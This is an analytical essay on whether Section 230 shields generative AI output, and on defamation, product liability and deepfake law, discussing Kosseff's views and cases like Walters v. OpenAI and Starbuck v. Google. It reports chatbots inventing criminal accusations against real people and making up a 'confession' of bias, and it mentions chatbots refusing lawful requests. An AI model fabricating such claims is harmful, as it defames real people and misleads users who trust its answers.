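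If the patient had polished the same review in a separate chatbot and pasted it in, the site would have kept its protection for identical words because it neither used nor provided any AI. If the site's own tool had added that several other patients had the same complaint, even current law probably wouldn't protect the site for that addition. The bill would therefore have changed the outcome most where the AI wasn't the source of the problem. Its benefit would have been certainty, because someone a chatbot defamed unprompted could have sued without first arguing about Section 230.

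R Street's *10 Favorite Tools the Blumenthal-Hawley AI Bill Would Destroy* lists everyday examples of this kind, starting with a person who uses ChatGPT to edit an essay. The think tank argues that the user should be liable in each case, and warns that any edit to a video, photo or text would make a lawsuit possible. The warning is exaggerated, because most edited posts break no law, but the bill's wording did cover ordinary editing tools.

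Chris Cox had suggested a simpler approach at the 2020 hearing. He advised senators to keep technical jargon out of statutes and to imagine a room of 50 people doing what the algorithm did. He said "the computer did it" would be the greatest loophole ever invented if it became an excuse. The test works well for the review site. If the 50 people had made up extra victims, they would have created the accusation, but not if they had only corrected the patient's spelling.

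### How the bill fares by Kosseff's principles

Kosseff's testimony and 2022 guide predate S. 1993, so applying his principles to the bill is an inference. The bill meets his first principle, at least for defamation, because a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud has a recognized legal claim that Section 230 might block. It fits less well with his advice to address problems "in a focused and tailored manner". The sponsors were aiming at AI companies, but the text covered any website with an AI feature.

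The exclusion's effect on moderation would probably have troubled Kosseff most. Suppose the review site has a language model screen every review, and the model lets the false one through. Holt could argue that the decision to publish involved generative AI. Subsection (c)(2)(A) would not help the site, because it protects only the removal of material. A rival site that screened nothing would keep its immunity, so the exclusion could discourage moderation, much as the Prodigy decision did.

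An amendment closer to his principles might deny a service protection for content its own AI system creates, to the extent that the system's contribution makes the content unlawful. The better reading of current law already provides roughly this, so the main reason to enact the amendment would be to spare victims years of litigation over the point.

### The case against a blanket rule, and the case for acting

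In late 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass S. 1993 by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual vote but fails if any senator objects. TechFreedom organized a letter against the bill. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023), reported that the signers included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. They said the bill "would threaten freedom of expression, content moderation, and innovation". Tech Policy Press' *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* still listed the bill as introduced in December 2023, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

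*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) opposes immunity for all generative AI because these systems often produce new content. It also opposes excluding all generative AI from Section 230, because that could affect other technologies that rely on the law and lead designers to build systems that only extract other people's text, even where a generated answer would be more useful.

The paper also identifies a bad incentive in current law, under which a company may keep its immunity if it ignores its model's falsehoods but lose it if it intervenes to reduce them. Subsection (c)(2) was meant to prevent that kind of penalty, and the paper argues that the law should not punish companies for using human feedback to make their models more truthful. S. 1993 kept (c)(2)(A), but that might not have solved the problem, because training a model to be accurate may not count as restricting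 access to objectionable material.

At a Senate hearing on March 18, 2026, Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged Congress to state that Section 230 does not cover what a chatbot writes. Carson (2026) argues in *Liability or Deniability?* that the law's text already excludes this output, because the company chose the training data, tuned the model and set the terms on which it runs. He still wants Congress to say so, and warns that courts could otherwise repeat *Zeran*, in which judges with no guidance from Congress gave a new industry a broad immunity that lawmakers have found very hard to undo.

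Carson draws a better line than S. 1993 did. He accepts that Section 230 may still protect a platform that merely hosts what users made with AI, but he would deny protection to the company that designs, trains and deploys the model. The polish button is still hard to classify, because the review site is a host and may also have deployed the model, but his distinction at least protects the site where the patient pasted in his text.

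More generally, Kosseff argues that Congress should not grant broad immunity to an industry whose future it cannot predict. He says Section 230 stopped courts from working out rules for platforms case by case, and he fears that Congress will do the same for AI if it blocks state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. He suggests independent audits, compulsory insurance, and liability standards that agencies can adjust to the level of risk.

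Kosseff's testimony supports part of this. He told the senators in 2020 that there was very little case law on how the old distributor rules would apply to modern platforms, and he saw that as a reason to be careful about repeal. The two positions are compatible because his strongest reason for caution applies much less to chatbot makers. Review sites and social networks built their businesses on an immunity that courts had clearly given them, so removing it could cause unforeseeable damage. Chatbot makers have never had a settled immunity to rely on.

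### Where the proposals stand

Other members of Congress have proposed ending Section 230 altogether. In 2024 Representatives Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, and Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, released a one-provision draft bill under which Section 230 would have "no force or effect after December 31, 2025". Reason's *The Worst Section 230 Bill Yet* attacked the draft as based on a misunderstanding of how the law works. Congress did not repeal the law by that date, and the Ninth Circuit was still interpreting it in August 2026.

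Kosseff's testimony suggests why it is risky to rely on a sunset to force Congress to agree on a replacement, which is the usual argument for one. Some critics want services to remove more and others want them to remove less, and he told the senators that "before we identify a solution, we must agree on a problem". If the deadline passed without a deal, Section 230 would be fully repealed, and he said nobody could predict the effects of that. A sunset would also be a poor way to deal with chatbots, because it would greatly affect every site that hosts what people write while changing little for a company whose system invents an accusation, if Section 230 does not cover that anyway.

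Narrower bills have problems too. Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* describes one that would remove protection from large social media platforms that knowingly host false information about how, when or where to vote. After a notification, which could come from a user, a platform would have 48 hours to remove the material, or 24 on election day. The bill has a specific target, as Kosseff recommends, and voting times are easy to check. But it relies on complaints instead of court orders, and he has warned that services facing liability after a complaint may delete lawful posts to be safe.

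Hawley has joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on legislation that Carson says would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. Congress had not passed it by March 2026, when Carson testified and urged senators to "move swiftly".

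## If Section 230 does not apply, when should false AI speech lead to liability?

If a court holds that Section 230 does not protect the company whose chatbot falsely accused Anna Holt of billing fraud, Holt must still prove defamation, as she would against a newspaper. The First Amendment also limits what speech can lead to liability. If a chatbot tells a user that the moon landing was staged, nobody has a legal claim, and Congress would struggle to create one.

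### Which lies the law protects

Kosseff thinks the law should mostly stay that way, and he defends it in *Liar in a Crowded Theater* (2023). The title plays on "fire in a crowded theater", an example the Supreme Court used in 1919 when it upheld a man's imprisonment for distributing pamphlets against the military draft. Kosseff told the Technology Policy Institute that people who want to restrict some kind of speech still quote the line as if it settled the matter. In 1969 the Court adopted a much stricter test, under which the government can punish a call to break the law only if the speaker intends imminent lawless action and is likely to cause it.

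According to the Cato Institute's *Liar in a Crowded Theater*, Kosseff argues that US law should keep protecting lies even though they can do huge damage. The usual justification is the "marketplace of ideas", in which truth beats falsehood if both can compete. Kosseff finds this incomplete rather than wrong, as Law & Liberty's *Free Speech Beyond the Marketplace* puts it, and he concedes that not everyone has equal access to the market. In the interview he relied more on the argument that even if the people who weaken speech rights mean well, a later government will inherit the power to decide what is false.

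Kosseff shows how hard that decision can be with an example unrelated to AI. At Ketanji Brown Jackson's Supreme Court confirmation hearings, Senator Josh Hawley pointed out that as a trial judge she had given sentences below the guidelines in seven child pornography cases. This was accurate, but Hawley left out that most federal judges did the same in such cases. Kosseff calls this ordinary politics, not misinformation. A law against misleading speech would require an official to decide how much context a senator must give the public.

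People have called Kosseff a free-speech absolutist, which he denies. He accepts that the government can punish perjury and lies to federal agents, and can stop a company from advertising a vitamin C pill as a cure for COVID. Fraud and defamation are also unprotected. As an example of defamation, he cited Fox News, which had recently paid $787.5 million to settle a suit by the voting-machine company Dominion over false claims about the 2020 election. He objects to adding exceptions whenever a new kind of speech looks harmful enough. Publishers Weekly's review of *Liar in a Crowded Theater* quotes his advice that judges and legislators "act with great caution before rolling back protections for allegedly false speech".

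For other falsehoods, Kosseff prefers rebutting the speech to banning it, and he wants the government to be free to respond too. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2012, when it threw out the conviction of Xavier Alvarez, a California water official who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Four justices suggested that the government could publish a database of real recipients instead. Kosseff objects when officials pressure platforms to delete lawful posts. He was uncomfortable that the FBI routinely contacted social media companies, and that politicians complained about health misinformation while threatening to revoke Section 230.

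### The actual malice rule

Defamation is the exception that matters most for chatbots, and it is hardest for public figures to prove because they must show actual malice. The Supreme Court created that requirement in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The *Times* had printed a civil rights advertisement with several small errors, such as saying that police had arrested Martin Luther King seven times when it was actually four. L.B. Sullivan, the Montgomery commissioner who oversaw the police, sued although the advertisement did not name him, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. Schafer (2023), in *Protecting Free Speech in a Post-Sullivan World*, notes that only 394 of the paper's 650,000 daily copies went to Alabama.

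Under the actual malice rule from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a public official suing for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it, so an honest mistake, even a careless one, is not enough. After Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch called on the Supreme Court to reconsider the rule, Kosseff and Matthew Schafer, a media lawyer, defended it in *How States and Congress Can Prepare for a Looming Threat* (2022). They argue that without it powerful people could silence critics by threatening ruinous lawsuits. Besides the newspaper, Sullivan had sued four Black ministers whose names appeared on the disputed advertisement without their permission, and Alabama officials seized their cars and homes.

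The two wanted legislators to write *Sullivan*'s protections into statute in case the Court overturned it. States could pass or strengthen anti-SLAPP laws, which let people sued for taking part in public debate seek early dismissal, usually before costly discovery. Congress could bar defamation suits that fail the *Sullivan* standard, using Section 230's clause on inconsistent state laws as a model. Courts were still applying *Sullivan* in July 2026.

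Five months before ChatGPT's release, Kosseff and Schafer recommended New York's rule, which requires actual malice in any suit over a matter of public interest, even if the plaintiff is a private person. If a court counted a dentist's alleged insurance fraud as such a matter, Holt might have to prove that someone at the AI company knew or suspected that the accusation was false. That would be nearly impossible for a sentence no employee had seen. The actual malice rule, which was meant to protect the *Times* and four ministers, would then mainly protect a software company. Kosseff's reasons for the rule do not require that result.

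### Two hallucinations in court

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found the answer suspicious and confirmed within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made it up. Walters sued OpenAI, and on May 19, 2025, a Georgia court ruled against him without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, still counted the ruling among the most significant judgments on AI and defamation.

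Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has got further with his suit against Google. He lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him between August and October 2025, including that he had been accused of raping a minor and that he had shot a man in the leg. Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, in July. That decision establishes much less than the Georgia ruling, because a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's allegations at this stage and ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Google also assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory.

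A defamation plaintiff must first show that a false statement about him reached someone else. Software can make it unclear whom a statement is about. In 2023 an aerospace educator named Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because its search engine had merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, who went to prison for trying to join the Taliban. Proving that anyone read the statement is even harder, because chatbot conversations are private and the company keeps the records. In Walters's case, Riehl was a known reader. Starbuck says that two people asked him about things Google's AI had told them, and that the AI generated a response saying it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could hardly claim its AI routinely produces falsehoods and then rely on its output as evidence. That is a good objection, but Judge Adams left it until after discovery,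 when Google's records may show who saw the statements.

The words must also read as a statement of fact. Kosseff raised this issue in November 2023, when he asked the Technology Policy Institute's hosts how credible AI was and whether people really believed it. The Georgia court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed ChatGPT's accusation. ChatGPT had warned him that it could be wrong, he knew from experience that it produced made-up information, and its training data ended before the lawsuit began. The court held that the accusation had no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it.

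This is convincing about Riehl but would be a poor general rule. Goldman, a law professor who thought the suit should never have been brought, points out that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, suing over hallucinations would be futile. A company could then get something like Section 230 immunity by adding a line of small print. Unlike a board member reading about his own foundation, someone choosing a dentist has no reason to doubt the accusation against Holt and can simply book with someone else. Delaware law does not require proof that the reader believed the statement, and Judge Adams would not consider Google's disclaimers without evidence of what they said and who saw them.

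### Fault without a state of mind

Fault is the hardest requirement to apply to chatbots. Actual malice depends on what somebody knew or doubted, and software has no state of mind. According to Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit*, Google argues that the standard cannot apply to automated systems that lack intent or awareness. If that meant a public figure could never win, an AI company would have more protection than a newspaper. But a newspaper company has no mind of its own either, so courts require the plaintiff to trace the knowledge or doubt to the people in the organization who were responsible for the publication.

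Walters tried to do this by arguing that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it hallucinated. The court classed him as a public figure because his show reached 1.2 million people every 15 minutes. It found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false, and it also relied on the company's efforts to reduce errors. This seems right under *Sullivan*, since an editor can know that her paper will print some mistakes this year without doubting the story in front of her.

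Starbuck has a stronger theory because Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 statements came later. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who could stop them, Google's failure to act may show that it knew the statements were false. He will eventually have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. He also says that Google's AI generated a confession to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. This is much weaker evidence, because the software makes up criminal records and could have made up the confession too.

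Liability after a warning resembles the distributor rule that *Zeran* rejected for platforms, and Kosseff's worry about that rule applies here too, although this is an inference. A company that fears a lawsuit may stop its chatbot from discussing anyone who complains. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name Brian Hood. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually reported the bribery. A politician with a real scandal could make the same threat. A platform may never find out whether a stranger's post is true, but an AI company can look for any source behind its own system's accusation. Holding the company liable only for repeating accusations that have no source would avoid much of the over-deletion that Kosseff fears.

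Private people generally need to show only negligence, so Holt's case would depend on how much care the company took. Walters failed to show negligence too. The Georgia court said that releasing a model known to make mistakes is not negligent in itself, because otherwise nobody could operate one, however careful they were. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its precautions industry-leading. Goldman notes that OpenAI largely sets the standard for its industry and so will probably always meet it. Holt could still bring her own expert to testify, for instance, that the system should have checked a criminal accusation against a source before showing it.

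Walters's case failed on damages too. He admitted he had suffered no actual harm, which also ruled out presumed damages, and he had not asked for the retraction that Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can claim punitive damages. Starbuck's allegations of emotional distress were enough for his case to continue. Holt would need to find patients who had gone elsewhere because of the chatbot, and most would never have told her.

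### Suing over the design

Some plaintiffs sue over how a chatbot works instead of over a false statement. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 following months of talking to the app's characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. She allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. She agreed that the company could raise its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the decision.

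Kosseff's comments in a 2023 interview with the Technology Policy Institute suggest more protection for chatbot output than Conway was ready to recognize. He said it would be dangerous for the Supreme Court to say that the First Amendment never covers what AI generates. He also explained, when discussing Russian propaganda, that Americans have a right to receive information even from a foreign government, which has no First Amendment rights. By the same logic, readers' rights could protect a chatbot's answers even though the chatbot has no rights of its own. This protection would not necessarily have defeated Garcia's case, because a company can check users' ages without changing what its characters say.

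This approach would do little for Holt, since her injury comes entirely from the content of the answer. Courts are wary of plaintiffs who rename a defamation claim to escape its requirements. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the preacher Jerry Falwell could not avoid the actual malice rule by suing *Hustler* magazine for emotional distress.

### AI as a censor

The AI chapter in Mchangama and Kosseff's *The Future of Free Speech* (2026) deals with AI as a means of suppressing speech. It appears in the part about the decline of free speech, alongside chapters on criminal defamation and government pressure on online services. *New book calls for a global recommitment to free speech* (2026), published by the think tank that shares the book's name and where both men hold positions, describes a "dual threat". Authoritarian governments can use AI for surveillance and censorship, while governments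 and companies in democracies can use it to restrict content in advance. Someone whose post is deleted can protest the removal of something that existed, but there may be nothing to appeal when a chatbot refuses to write something lawful.

Conklin, in *A Review of The Future of Free Speech*, thinks the book may be too alarmist about technology. He quotes its warning that combining AI with neurotechnology (devices that connect to the brain) "brings us closer to a dystopian reality", and recalls that people once feared the printing press too. The book's two writers make a similar criticism themselves when they accuse European politicians of panicking about deepfakes.

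### Sexual images and election fakes

Deepfakes are realistic recordings or images of things that never happened. The two most disputed kinds are fake recordings of candidates, which do harm only if voters believe them, and fake sexual images, which humiliate the people in them even when everyone knows they are fake. Correction, Kosseff's preferred remedy, therefore does almost nothing for victims of sexual deepfakes, and the case for legal liability is much stronger there.

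The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. Publishing a fake image of an adult is a crime only if the publisher intended or caused harm and the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, and the Act gives victims no new right to sue.

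The Act punishes publishing an image or threatening to publish it, so generating a fake of an adult and keeping it private does not violate it. The removal rule goes further than Kosseff's 2020 advice, which relied on court orders. A complainant only has to identify the image and sign a statement that they believe in good faith it is nonconsensual, so it is easy to get a lawful picture removed too. For most victims the speed is worth that risk, because a moderator can usually see what kind of image it is, even if they can't tell whether the person consented.

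States have been passing laws against political deepfakes since 2019, according to First Amendment Watch's *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?*. These laws raise First Amendment problems more directly, since they restrict speech about candidates and can cover satire. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law after the maker of a parody Kamala Harris advertisement sued. The judge said counterspeech was a less restrictive alternative. Older laws cover some of the worst cases. When a political consultant used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's 2024 primary, the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under its rules against faking caller ID.

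The strongest objection to Kosseff's position is that a correction may come too late. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, while the country's rules restricted campaigning, a fake recording appeared in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Nobody has shown that it changed the result, but the party had very little time to answer. *Digital Doppelgängers*, a student essay, argues that deepfakes overwhelm after-the-fact remedies and also weaken trust in genuine recordings. It proposes a narrow new category of unprotected speech for harmful deepfakes.

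Kosseff's nearest reply is about the 2024 elections, in which some two billion people were eligible to vote. In *Elite Panic and the Push to Regulate "Misinformation"* (2026), an excerpt from the book that ran in Reason, Mchangama and Kosseff recall that a vice president of the European Commission had compared political deepfakes to "an atomic bomb". After the elections, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, studied the European Union, French and British votes and found "no clear evidence" that AI disinformation had affected the results or shifted attitudes on a large scale. Mchangama and Kosseff conclude that fear of deepfakes did more to justify censorship than deepfakes did to mislead voters.

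This is good evidence against emergency laws passed in a panic. It is weaker evidence about the future, because AI tools have improved greatly since 2024, and a fake that moves too few votes for a national study to detect could still decide a close local race. The book's examples of successful counterspeech don't fully solve the problem either. Conklin praises its account of Daryl Davis, a Black man who persuaded more than 200 members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave by talking with them. But Davis could spend as long as he needed with each person, which a candidate with two days left before an election can't do. Keck complains more broadly, in *Is there a global free speech recession?*, that the book documents the excesses of democracies that regulate disinformation but doesn't fully explore the costs of leaving it alone.

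The loss of trust in recordings is the hardest part of the objection for Kosseff to answer, because counterspeech works only if people accept some evidence as genuine. But a ban on deepfakes would not restore that trust, since a politician caught on a real recording could still call it fake.
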